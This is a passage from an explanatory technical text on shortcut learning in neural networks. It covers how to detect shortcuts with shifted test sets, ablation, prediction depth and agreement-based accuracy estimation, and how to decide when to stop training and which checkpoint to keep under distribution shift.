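If retraining the last layer makes little difference, the old one may have been fine, or the earlier layers may not have learned the core feature well enough for any last layer to use. On the difficult domino images, retraining raised accuracy on balanced data from about 69% to 78%, but a network trained without the correlation reached 85%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group, but that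 the models remained susceptible to shortcuts.

One reason may be that shortcut learning affects the whole network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers. One network in each pair learned from data without a shortcut. The other shared some of that network's layers and trained the rest on data with the shortcut. The researchers varied which layers the networks shared to measure how much each part contributed to the loss of accuracy. No single block of layers accounted for all of it. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and later layers by losing information about the core feature, which a new last layer can't restore.

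### Different rules with the same validation accuracy

Even a network with no trace of the suspected shortcut may not have learned the intended rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The intended rule is to accept a string if its brackets are properly nested, meaning every closing bracket matches an earlier opening one. The shortcut is to accept a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Both rules give the right answer for every training and validation string, and all 270 models reached at least 99% validation accuracy.

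The shifted set contained 1,000 strings with equal numbers of brackets but wrong nesting. The table shows how three rules classify some short strings:

| String | Set | Nesting | Counting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Training and validation | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| `((()` | Training and validation | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| `)))(` | Training and validation | Reject | Reject | Reject |
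| `())(` | Shifted | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| `))((` | Shifted | Reject | Accept | Reject |

Sixty-six models accepted every shifted string, as the counting rule predicts. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90% of them, and only three rejected them all. The number of layers and the amount of weight decay had large effects, but models that differed only in their seed could also behave very differently.

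Eighteen models followed a rule the researchers had not planned for. They accepted a shifted string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. This rule would score only about 75% on the validation set, because it accepts about half of the strings it should reject. These models scored at least 99% there, so they must have used something else on the validation strings and switched to the first-symbol rule on the shifted ones.

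Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol rule is vestigial, meaning that the network learned it early in training, stopped needing it, and never removed it. The rule had no visible effect on familiar data but determined what 18 models did on the shifted data. All 18 were among the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay used the counting rule instead. Many of the one-layer models that ended up counting had earlier gone through a period when their shifted accuracy matched the first-symbol rule. The researchers did not isolate the part of the network responsible, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

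A perfect score on this shifted set would not prove that a model had learned nesting either. The correct answer for every string in the set is to reject it, so a model that rejected anything unusual would also score 100%. The set would need some unusual but properly nested strings to tell the two models apart.

### What attention patterns predicted

Li and colleagues also asked whether they could tell which rule a model would follow without running it on shifted strings. They looked for attention heads that tracked nesting. A string breaks the nesting rule wherever the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. In some heads, the attention from the end of the string clearly separated these positions from the others. They called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant validation strings.

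Of the two- and three-layer models with such a head, 96% rejected more than half of the shifted strings. Of all the models that rejected more than half, 68% had the head. Checking for the head therefore gave few false positives but missed about a third of the models that leaned towards nesting.

When the researchers fitted predictors on 150 models and tested them on the other 120, a predictor using only depth, width and weight decay ranked the models more accurately than one using the heads, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85. But on combinations of depth and weight decay that the predictors had not seen, the predictor using only these settings did barely better than chance (0.54), while the heads still helped (0.73).

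The researchers repeated the analysis on 79 language models trained on the grammar task of turning statements into questions, looking for heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary verb. Of the models with such a head, 76% followed the correct rule. The reported figures imply that about 67% of all the models did, so having such a head is only a modest sign that a model follows the rule.

Ablation tests whether part of a network contributes to a behaviour by disabling that part and measuring what changes. Li and colleagues disabled every attention head by making it spread its attention evenly over all earlier symbols. This lowered some models' accuracy on the shifted strings, as expected if the heads helped to apply the nesting rule. Accuracy rose in models with another type of hierarchical head. Models with these heads were more likely to follow the rule, even though the heads interfered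 with applying it. In the grammar task, disabling the heads changed almost nothing.

There are several possible reasons. A head may be a by-product of learning the rule, or other parts of the network may take over when it stops working. Some heads also behaved differently on shifted strings than on familiar ones. Validation accuracy fell by only 0.6% on average after the ablation, and this change was a poor predictor of the change in accuracy on shifted strings. Li and colleagues conclude that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence against the proposed mechanism.

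### Memorised exceptions

A network can also memorise the conflicting training examples as exceptions to the shortcut. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) shows this with a simple classifier. When the inputs had no details that identified individual examples, the classifier learned the shortcut first and then moved to the core feature. When each input had its own identifying details, the classifier kept the shortcut, used those details to memorise the conflicting examples, and failed on new ones.

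*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) explains why a network might rely on the shortcut rather than the core feature. If the core feature is noisier than the shortcut, relying on it leaves the network more exceptions to memorise.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* looks for memorisation in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds:

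| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% |

Training accuracy was 12 to 13 points above test accuracy in the two conflicting groups, but the gap was about one point or less in the other groups. The researchers then disabled the three channels (the convolutional network's equivalent of neurons) with the largest weights. For waterbirds on land, this changed training accuracy by 10.7 points but test accuracy by only 0.3, as if those channels had stored particular training images.

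The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, so 10.7 points is six birds. For landbirds on water, disabling the same three channels changed test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy, although disabling only one channel gave the expected pattern. The network also misclassified about half of the landbirds on water even in training, so memorisation can't explain most of its failure.

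Memorised exceptions can close the gap only if the shifted set is too similar to the training set, as it could be if someone built it by pasting training birds onto new backgrounds. Comparing accuracy on conflicting training examples with accuracy on conflicting examples of birds that are not in the training set tests for this. If the two are about equal, memorisation did not close the gap.

### Five tests, cheapest first

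Developers can test the model on **a second shifted set**, which takes a single scoring run if they set one aside before training, as recommended earlier. If the model does equally well on it, selection on the first set did not cause the apparent recovery. If accuracy is many points lower, selection is unlikely to be the whole reason, since its effects are usually small. The first set may have left part of the shortcut intact, or the second may be harder. Developers can use a control model to check whether the second set is harder.

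**Pairs that differ only in the shortcut.** Developers can show the model the same bird on land and on water and count how often its answer changes. This detects changes that cancel out in the overall accuracy. If the answer changes for none of 2,000 pairs, the true rate is probably below 0.15%, at least for similar inputs. Developers should also record how much the model's confidence changes. In the example with $\gamma_c = 5$ and $\gamma_s = 1.1$, no answer would change, but the output would move by 2.2 each time. If blurring the photograph reduced $\gamma_c$ to 1 and left $\gamma_s$ unchanged, the model would misclassify the bird when the background conflicts with it.

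**Testing new combinations of features** requires new data and an idea of which other rules would fit the results so far. For the bracket task, developers could add long, properly nested strings and badly nested strings that begin with an opening bracket and end with a closing one. For birds, they could combine conflicting backgrounds with blur, unusual poses or backgrounds that never appeared in training, such as snow. If the model succeeds, developers can rule out the other rules that would have failed on these inputs. A failure shows that the model has not learned the intended rule in a form that covers these inputs, but developers need a control model to tell whether the cause is a shortcut or the difficulty of the inputs.

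**Feature decoding** requires labels for the shortcut and access to the network's internal signals. Qiu and colleagues used up to 2,000 examples to fit the decoder and up to 2,000 others to test it. The data must be balanced, because if the background matched the bird in 95% of examples, a decoder could predict the background with 95% accuracy just by recognising the bird. Comparing the results with those from the network before training is also useful, because Qiu and colleagues found that pretrained networks often contained the core feature from the start.

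If a decoder can predict the shortcut from a layer's activations, the network still represents the shortcut but may not use it. If the decoder does no better than chance, that layer has no simple linear representation of the shortcut. Another layer might, so testing several layers is worthwhile.

**Ablation** takes the most work because developers first have to find the parts of the network that might carry the shortcut. If disabling them makes the paired predictions more alike and leaves accuracy on consistent examples high, those parts probably carried it. If nothing changes, the developers may have chosen the wrong parts, or other parts may have compensated. For comparison, developers can disable the same number of randomly chosen neurons. They should measure the effect of ablation on both shifted and familiar data, since the bracket models responded differently to the two.

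None of these tests can establish that a recovery will last, and the relapses Chou and Hoang reported show that it may not. A shortcut that remains in the network could also return during later fine-tuning, because the new training would only have to increase some existing weights. In the CIFAR-10 texture experiments, one epoch was enough for such a change. Developers who plan to train a model further should repeat at least the first two tests afterwards.

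### Is good behaviour enough?

Some developers will see no need for the last two tests if the model passes the others, because users care about getting the right answers and a shortcut that never changes an answer does no harm. Decoding can also raise false alarms. A good bird classifier may well represent the background, and Qiu and colleagues point out that a correlated feature can sometimes be useful. Internal evidence was hard to interpret even in the tiny bracket models, where researchers knew both candidate rules in advance.

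The case for examining a model's internals is that developers can only test behaviour on inputs they have thought of. No validation score would have revealed the first-symbol rule. Li and colleagues argue that internal evidence is valuable if it predicts behaviour on new inputs, even when ablation doesn't confirm a causal role. They compare this to genetics, where a trait can be a useful predictor before anyone knows the mechanism. But they acknowledge that their predictions came from comparing hundreds of models trained on the same task, which a developer with one large model can't do.

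Behavioural tests should carry more weight than internal evidence in deciding whether to trust a model on a known kind of input. Testing a bracket model on a thousand badly nested strings gives a much more reliable estimate of how often it accepts such strings than examining its attention heads does. Internal evidence is more useful for deciding what to test next. For example, if a decoder shows that a bird classifier still represents water, developers can test the classifier on blurred photographs of landbirds at sea.

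## Monitoring a run without a shifted test set

Developers can build a shifted test set only if they suspect a particular shortcut or have labelled data from a place where it fails. A hospital may not know that its scanner leaves a mark on every image, or it may have thousands of X-rays from another site but no diagnoses for them. Validation accuracy doesn't help. In the Dominoes experiment, it was about 99% or higher whether the networks had learned the core feature or ignored it. Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs elsewhere, such as in training statistics, the network's internal layers, and unlabelled data from the new setting.

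### Predicting a gap before it opens

Monin tested whether ordinary training statistics can predict a gap. The task was to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and a single coloured pixel in the top left corner always matched the label. The shifted test set omitted the pixel. The small convolutional network could reach 95% accuracy within ten epochs when it trained without the pixel, so the digits were not too hard for it.

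A gap counted as open from the first step where the two accuracies differed by more than 5 points, if they also differed by that much in at least 81 of the next 90 steps. Some gaps opened within a few hundred steps and many others much later. Of the runs that went at least 500 steps before the gap opened, 40% to 45% went at least 800. The late gaps generally opened because accuracy on the clean digits collapsed. These networks had apparently learned something about the digits, then stopped relying on it once they learned to use the pixel.

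Monin's predictor is a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a probability. After each training step, it estimates how likely a gap is to open within the next 200 steps. It uses nine quantities from the last 100 steps:

- the loss and accuracy on the current training batch
- the size of the gradient and the size of the weights
- how far the weights have moved since the previous step and since the start of training
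- the network's average confidence, its average confidence when it is right, and the entropy of its predictions, which is high when the network is unsure

The predictor's 36 inputs are the current value, mean, standard deviation and slope of each quantity. Monin trained it on runs of the convolutional network, then applied it unchanged to new runs of that network and to runs of a small fully connected network. A gap was about to open in half of the test cases, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50.

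| Inputs | Convolutional network | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| All nine quantities | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| All nine, means only | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Weights and gradients | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Training step only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last row shows that the predictor had not simply learned when gaps usually open. Two further batches of convolutional runs gave similar results, with accuracies of 0.72 and 0.71 for the full predictor. The signal did not depend on training loss and training accuracy, since the predictor's accuracy was still 0.67 to 0.71 without them.

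Confidence and entropy transferred best to the other network, probably because they mean the same thing in any classifier. The size of the weights, by contrast, depends on how many weights there are and how they are arranged. The predictor that used weights and gradients did worse than guessing on the fully connected network.

### False alarms

All of these accuracies come from runs that ended in a gap. Someone monitoring a new run also needs to know how often the predictor raises an alarm when no gap is coming, so Monin applied it to 100 convolutional runs without a gap. A predictor that used only the current values, which had an accuracy of 0.61 to 0.63 in the earlier test, raised an alarm at 75% to 82% of the steps. With means only, the rate was 9% to 13%, and with all 36 inputs it was about 3%. Compared with using means only, using all 36 inputs had added at most three points of accuracy,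 but it removed at least two thirds of the false alarms.

Even a 3% false-alarm rate is high for a monitor that runs after every step. A full run has about 11,700 steps at which the predictor can be scored, so the predictor would raise about 350 false alarms. A persistence rule would remove them if they were scattered, but not if they came in one long block. The fully connected network developed a gap in every run, so the predictor's false-alarm rate on that network is unknown.

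Monin also trained both networks on digits without the pixel, but only to check that they could learn the task. Applying the predictor to those runs would be a useful control, because the predictor might detect any burst of fast learning, whether or not a shortcut caused it.

The predictor doesn't take shifted data as input, but Monin needed such data to build it. Monin used accuracy on shifted data to determine when each gap opened, when to end a run early, and which runs to include. The analysis excluded runs whose gap opened within the first 500 steps, so the results don't cover the fastest gaps. The shortcut was also the same pixel for both networks. A developer worried about an unknown shortcut would have to train the predictor on an artificial one and hope that the signal carried over to the unknown one. Monin does not claim that it would, and the experiments do not cover imperfect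 shortcuts or large models.

### Prediction depth

Murali and colleagues also propose monitoring prediction depth, their measure of difficulty in the Dominoes experiment. Prediction depth is the layer at which an image's classification settles. To find it, they take a vote at each layer among the labels of the 29 training images with the most similar internal representations. Early in training, many images have no clear result, so they call the depth undefined if the vote is close to a tie in any of the last three layers.

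They then plot how many images have each depth. A peak in the early layers means the network can classify many images using a feature that needs little processing. In all of their experiments, the peak was visible within two epochs, because early layers tend to settle first during training.

One experiment used images of Japanese characters with a white patch whose location indicated which of the ten characters was shown. The mean depth was 1.1 with the patch and 5.3 without it. The network trained with the patch classified about 8% of ordinary characters correctly, compared with about 98% for a network trained without it.

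A more realistic case involved detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so a network can use a drain in the image as a shortcut. After one epoch, the plot had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed afterwards, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned the harder images. Heatmaps of the pixels that mattered to the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant marks. The trained network had an AUC of 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients in both comparisons.

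An early peak shows that a feature is easy, but the feature may still be the right one. Ordinary handwritten digits have a mean depth of 2.2, even though their shapes are not a shortcut. The peaks in the X-ray plot were suspicious because radiologists find the diagnosis difficult. Someone therefore has to judge how hard the task should be, and then find out what the early layers respond to. Heatmaps may not be reliable enough for this. *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information* (Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies that found such explanations ineffective.

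Prediction depth can also miss complex shortcuts. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland, Goatman and colleagues, 2024) reports that in medical images, the depth at which a shortcut appears is correlated with its visual complexity, so a complex one might produce no early peak. Replacing prediction depth with a measure that takes less compute makes this problem worse. When Murali and colleagues estimated difficulty from the uncertainty of several very small networks, they found simple marks on the X-rays but not the drains. A network of that size had an AUC of only 0.58 even when they trained it to detect drains.

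A developer who checks only the first two epochs will miss a shortcut that the network learns later. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, texture became predictive late in training.

### Which accuracy plots are insufficient

Murali and colleagues conclude that accuracy plots are not enough to detect harmful shortcuts. This holds for training and validation accuracy, which developers usually watch, but their own results show that accuracy on a shifted test set is enough. Blanking out the shortcut in the dominoes immediately exposed the problem. In another experiment, a network that distinguished cows on grass from birds on water reached 97.2% accuracy on its training images but only 59.9% on photographs with the backgrounds swapped.

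Data from the training distribution can be enough to detect a shortcut if someone has labelled it. The difference between 0.94 and 0.74 appeared when the researchers split the sick patients by whether they had a drain. The dataset did not record drains, so they trained a separate network to find them, using labels extracted from the radiology reports of another dataset. They could do this only because they already suspected that drains were the shortcut.

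Prediction depth is useful mainly because it requires neither a shifted test set nor specifying the shortcut. It does not necessarily give an earlier warning than accuracy on a shifted test set, which can also reveal a gap in the first epoch.

### Mutual information

Adnan and colleagues measure the mutual information between an image and the network's representation of it, which is how much the representation reveals about the image. A network that classifies by a patch in the corner can discard the rest of the image, so the mutual information should fall once the network learns to use the patch.

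They tested this on odd and even digits, with a white patch on every even digit. The mutual information rose at first and then dropped sharply. From about that point, the loss on clean digits began to increase. The mutual information fell much less when the shortcut was imperfect, with the patch on only 80% or 90% of the even digits. Because odd digits never have a patch, putting one on 80% of the even digits still gives a correlation strength of about 90%. This method could therefore miss shortcuts as strong as many of those in earlier sections.

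In photographs of faces where hair colour predicted the label, the mutual information levelled off at a lower value than it did without the shortcut. A developer who has only the run with the shortcut would not know what value to expect. A more basic problem is that mutual information is very hard to estimate for ordinary networks, so the researchers used the theory of infinitely wide networks to calculate an upper bound. Because of these two problems, the method is not yet practical for monitoring a run.

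### Blurring the training images

A fully trained network can also help identify the training examples that conflict with an unknown shortcut. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurred every training image in Waterbirds and recorded whether the network's prediction changed. It changed for about 70% of the shortcut-conflicting birds, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The method needs no background labels or shifted data.

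Most of the flagged images were false positives, because images consistent with the shortcut are much more common. Of the 462 flagged birds, 169 (37%) conflicted with the shortcut, compared with 5% of the whole training set, so someone looking through the flagged images would be much more likely to notice the unusual backgrounds. Giving the flagged images more weight in a second round of training raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%. With the true background labels, it reached 85.8%.

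Kumar's explanation is that the network memorises conflicting examples individually, which makes its answers on them fragile. A simpler possibility is that the network falls back on the background, because blurring removes the fine detail of the bird but keeps the background's colour. If so, the method would work badly for a shortcut like Monin's coloured pixel, which blurring could erase. The results come from one dataset and a single seed, and Kumar did not vary the amount of blur.

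### Estimating shifted accuracy from agreement

If developers have unlabelled data from the new setting, they can try to estimate the missing accuracy curve. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier finding that, on many benchmarks, models with higher validation accuracy also have higher shifted accuracy, and that the relationship is close to linear once both accuracies are transformed with $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal function.

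Drawing that line requires labels, but measuring agreement does not. The agreement of two models is the fraction of examples on which they give the same answer. Baek and colleagues found that when the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, their agreements lie on nearly the same line. Developers can therefore measure the agreement of each pair of models on the validation set and on the unlabelled data, fit the slope $a$ and intercept $b$, and use them to estimate accuracy:

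$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{val}}) + b.$$

For one rebuilt version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreements gave $a = 0.857$ and $b = -0.205$. With these values, the estimated shifted accuracy of a model with 95% validation accuracy is 88.6%. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

The models can be checkpoints from a single run, so the method suits monitoring. Baek and colleagues used a refined version of the calculation to estimate accuracy on shifted data throughout training, with an average error of 2.2 points on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 set and 3.6 points on the rebuilt ImageNet set.

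Developers can also check whether the estimate is reliable using only the unlabelled data. If the agreements do not lie on a line, the accuracies probably don't either. For images of tumour tissue from different hospitals, a line explained only 23% of the variation in agreement and 26% of the variation in accuracy, and the estimate's average error was 5.5 points.

### When agreement fails

Shortcuts undermine this method because models that use the same shortcut make the same mistakes. Two bird classifiers that rely only on the background would agree on every photograph in a reversed test set and get all of them wrong. Checkpoints from one run are probably more likely to share a shortcut than separately trained models. The problem also affects language models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that when one language model checks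 another, agreement doesn't show whether the answer is correct or both models made the same error.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods, including agreement, for predicting accuracy on shifted data without labels. For each of 29 shifted datasets, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the true accuracies of a set of models. A correlation of 1 means that the method ranked the models in the correct order.

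| Shifted dataset | Rank correlation for agreement |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar damage | 0.99 |
| Waterbirds | 0.47 |
| CelebA (faces, with gender as a shortcut for hair colour) | 0.16 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays, with race and sex as shortcuts) | −0.53 |

On CheXpert, agreement tended to rank the worse models higher. Another method, which measures how well the network's features separate the predicted classes, matched agreement's correlation on Waterbirds (0.48) and had much higher correlations on CelebA (0.60) and CheXpert (0.78). But none of the ten methods exceeded 0.7 on more than one of these three datasets. The best method on Waterbirds had a correlation of 0.83 there but −0.75 on CheXpert.

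Each of these three shifted sets contained only the group on which models usually do worst, such as waterbirds on land. Every example in such a group has the same label, which could make an estimator fail even without a shortcut. Yu and colleagues checked this by testing single classes from another image collection that had no strong shortcut. Agreement still had correlations of 0.68 to 0.92, so having only one class does not explain the failures. Shortcuts are the most likely cause, although the collections differ in other ways and each of the three shortcut datasets had only 30 models.

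The built-in check may not catch these failures. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard benchmarks for subsets where models with higher validation accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets contained more than half of the shifted examples, even though accuracy on the full shifted set rose with validation accuracy. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that this upward trend appears because many benchmarks leave the harmful shortcuts unchanged. If so, agreement has looked most accurate on the datasets where developers least need to detect shortcuts.

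### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training statistics | Earlier runs with a shifted test set, to train the predictor | Gaps that open very early, and perhaps shortcuts unlike those in the earlier runs |
| Prediction depth | Labelled training data and access to every layer | Complex shortcuts and those that the network adopts later |
| Mutual information | A network wide enough for the theory to apply | Imperfect shortcuts |
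| Blurring | A finished network and its training data | Shortcuts that blurring removes |
| Agreement | Unlabelled shifted data and at least three models or checkpoints | Mistakes that the models share |

Prediction depth is the best starting point for a developer who has only the training data, because it works early and on ordinary networks. Blurring can then supply a list of images to inspect at the end of the run. Agreement is the only method in the table that estimates the size of the gap, but a small estimate should not reassure anyone who has reason to suspect a shortcut.

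Once one of these methods has suggested a candidate shortcut, even a small shifted test set is more informative than further monitoring. Suppose a developer collects and labels 50 shortcut-conflicting examples, and the model gets 10 of them right. The 95% Wilson interval for its accuracy on such examples runs from 11% to 33%. If validation accuracy is 95%, the gap is large enough to show a serious problem, and the developer can then use a control model to establish whether the shortcut is the cause.

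## Deciding when to stop and which checkpoint to keep

If the gap comes from leakage, as in the blood-cell images, the developer needs to split the data better. If it comes from a shortcut, the developer can stop the run, train for longer, return to an earlier checkpoint, or change the data or the training method. The choice depends mainly on whether the training data contain enough shortcut-conflicting examples for the model to learn the core feature, and on whether accuracy on such examples is rising or falling.

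| Response | Evidence in favour | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Shifted accuracy has peaked and is falling, or similar runs never recovered | The run might have recovered later |
| Train for longer | Accuracy on conflicting examples is rising, or similar runs recovered | The model may stay on the shortcut, or recover and relapse |
| Keep an earlier checkpoint | Shifted accuracy was clearly higher there and validation accuracy was already good | The high score may reflect luck or a quirk of the shifted set |
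| Change the data | Conflicting examples are missing or very rare | The new examples may contain a new shortcut |
| Change the training method | Conflicting examples exist, but the model ignores or memorises them | The method may give weight to the wrong examples |

Stopping is the easiest choice to reverse, because the run can resume from the same point if the developer saves the optimiser's internal state along with the weights.

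### Stopping too early

In ordinary early stopping, a developer ends training when the validation error starts to rise and keeps the weights that had the lowest validation error. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains why this usually works, using a cat-and-dog classifier as an example. The model tends to learn the essential features first, because they reduce the error most. When the model begins to learn features that do not generalise, the validation error rises.

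Both parts of this argument can fail when the model learns a shortcut. Learning the shortcut may reduce the error most at the start, and it does not raise the validation error because the shortcut also works on the validation set. Validation accuracy then levels off while the model still relies on the shortcut, and a rule that allows only a few epochs without improvement ends the run. In Murty and colleagues' grammar experiments, stopping at that point would have missed the recovery.

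Early stopping can also fail when no one has identified a shortcut. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a language model fine-tuned for 50 epochs to carry out tasks in a simulated environment. Validation loss typically reached its minimum within the first few epochs, but the success rate on both familiar and harder tasks could keep improving until much later. Some late checkpoints were suddenly much worse, so keeping the last one isn't a safe default either.

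### When waiting is a gamble

Waiting is least promising when the correlation is perfect. In Monin's digits, the coloured pixel always matches the label, so a network that has learned to use it makes no training errors that could push it towards using the digits. To recover, the network would need information from elsewhere, such as the copying task that helped the grammar models. Waiting is also less promising for small models. In Chou and Hoang's main task, none of the smallest models recovered when the shortcut was right 90% of the time.

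Earlier seeds give a rough estimate of the chance that a run will recover. If none of ten runs recovered, the 95% Wilson interval for the recovery rate is 0% to 28%, and if eight did, it is 49% to 94%. When the rate is in between, running several seeds can be a better use of compute than one very long run. For example, if 30% of runs recover within a certain number of epochs, five runs of that length have an 83% chance of producing at least one recovery.

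Longer training also can't help if the shortcut is part of the solution that training converges to. Lim and colleagues calculated this solution for a linear network whose training examples form clusters in perpendicular directions. The weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k m_k}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k m_k^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the examples, $m_k$ is the distance of its mean from zero, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within clusters. Training time does not appear in the formula. Suppose $m_k$ and $\bar\sigma^2$ are both 1. A cluster with 45% of the examples then gets a weight of 0.31, and one with 5% gets 0.05. If the developer rebalances the data so that all four clusters have 25%, each gets 0.20.

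Lim and colleagues also analysed a training method that penalises very confident outputs, and showed that the shortcut could still dominate the decision boundary. In this model, therefore, changing the data helps but training for longer does not. The result is a reason to doubt that a run will recover, although nonlinear networks sometimes do.

### Brain tumours and synthetic training data

In the opposite problem, a model learns something useful early and then loses it. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Brain Tumor Segmentation with Image-based Prompts*, trained a network to outline brain tumours without labelled tumours. They added unusually bright artificial regions, sometimes with a darker part inside, to scans of brains without tumours and trained the network to find these regions.

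The network could learn either a general rule for finding abnormal brightness or the particular texture of the artificial regions. That texture is a shortcut because it identifies the regions in every training image but does not appear in real tumours. The researchers assumed that the network learns the general rule first, in which case accuracy on real tumours would rise and later fall while the training loss kept improving. They illustrated this with a schematic curve rather than measured data.

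Zhang and colleagues created a separate validation task because held-out images with the same kind of artificial regions as the training images would reveal the turning point too late. A model that relies on texture would do well on those images too. The training regions were blurred and had soft edges, while the regions in the validation task kept the texture of the original scan and had sharp edges. They used performance on this task to choose which checkpoint to keep and whether to limit training to 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 epochs.

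They then compared the network's outlines of real tumours with experts' outlines. The scores are Dice coefficients, which range from 0 (no overlap) to 100 (a perfect match).

| Test scans | With the validation task | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS2021 (1,251 patients) | 79.56 | 40.94 |
| BTFLAIR (67 scans) | 70.60 | 46.00 |

On BraTS2021, the network chosen with the validation task found 82.9% of the tumour tissue on average, while the network chosen without it found 32.7%. The second network may have learned to rely on the artificial texture. These scores are strong evidence for using the validation task, but they compare finished models, so they do not show when accuracy peaked or how quickly it fell.

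*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) measured such peaks. Its networks recognised activities like walking and climbing stairs from a phone's motion sensors, and were tested on new datasets or new phone positions on the body. Accuracy on the new data tended to peak earlier than validation accuracy. For one network, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the new data came at step 3,500 on average, while the one with the highest validation accuracy came at step 4,700.

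Choosing checkpoints by validation accuracy considerably reduced the gains from the most elaborate training recipes. The chosen checkpoints beat ordinary training by 2.3 points on new datasets and 2.0 points on new phone positions, while the best checkpoints from the same runs beat it by 4.3 and 7.6 points. The last two figures are somewhat too high because the researchers chose and scored the best checkpoints on the same data.

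### A shifted set used for selection

Choosing a checkpoint by its accuracy on the shifted test set introduces the same bias, so the chosen checkpoint's score on that set is no longer a fair estimate. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies have independent errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be about 1.9 points too high on average. Real checkpoints share much of their error, so the inflation is usually smaller.

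A quirk of the shifted test set can distort the choice of checkpoint more than chance does. In *What Does LOL Measure?*, Srinivasan (2026) trained a network to brighten dark photographs for 20,000 steps and scored it every 1,000 steps. In one benchmark, the target images in the test set were 14% darker than those in the training set. The test score peaked at step 2,000, when the network's images were still too dark and happened to match the darker test targets.

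Choosing that checkpoint raised the test score by 0.9 and 2.0 decibels in two runs, although its validation score was about 3 decibels below the best. In another benchmark, the validation and test curves moved together, and choosing on the test set added only 0.08 to 0.16 decibels. That benchmark had only 15 test images, compared with 100 in the first, so sampling error does not explain the larger gain in the first.

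A developer who selects on a shifted set therefore needs a third set for the final estimate, which is why we recommended a second shifted set earlier. It should contain different underlying examples, since the same birds on new backgrounds would share many of the selection set's errors. It also helps if the set has a different kind of shift, since a new sample of photographs with darker answers would have favored Srinivasan's undertrained network, as the first sample did.

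### Model selection under shift since 2020

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) showed how much the selection rule can affect a comparison of training methods. The study trained 45,900 networks on several sources of data to perform well on a new one, using three selection rules. The first rule used held-out examples from the training sources. The second left out each training source in turn and tested on it. The third, called oracle selection, used held-out examples from the new source.

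The table shows two methods on Colored-MNIST. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that predict the label the same way in every source.

| Selection data | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training sources | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training source left out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Held-out examples from the new source | 58.5% | 70.2% |

IRM was either no better than ordinary training or almost 12 points better, depending on how the researchers chose among models. They concluded that a training method is incomplete without a selection rule. They did not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods, but when they used it for comparison, they limited each method to 20 queries and barred early stopping, so each query scored only the final checkpoint of a run.

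Researchers still use different data to tune and select models. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensors, relies mainly on validation data from the training sources. It also reports oracle results, but warns that they can be optimistic. *PEER pressure* (2025) followed earlier work in tuning its settings on the oracle test set, but also checked its results with two validation sets made from the source data.

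*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that no rule that uses only source data can always find the best checkpoint. Suppose two checkpoints give different answers to some input. One possible target consists only of that input, labelled with the first checkpoint's answer, and another consists of the same input, labelled with the second's. The source data are identical in both cases, but the best checkpoint is different. A selection rule therefore has to assume something about how the target differs from the sources.

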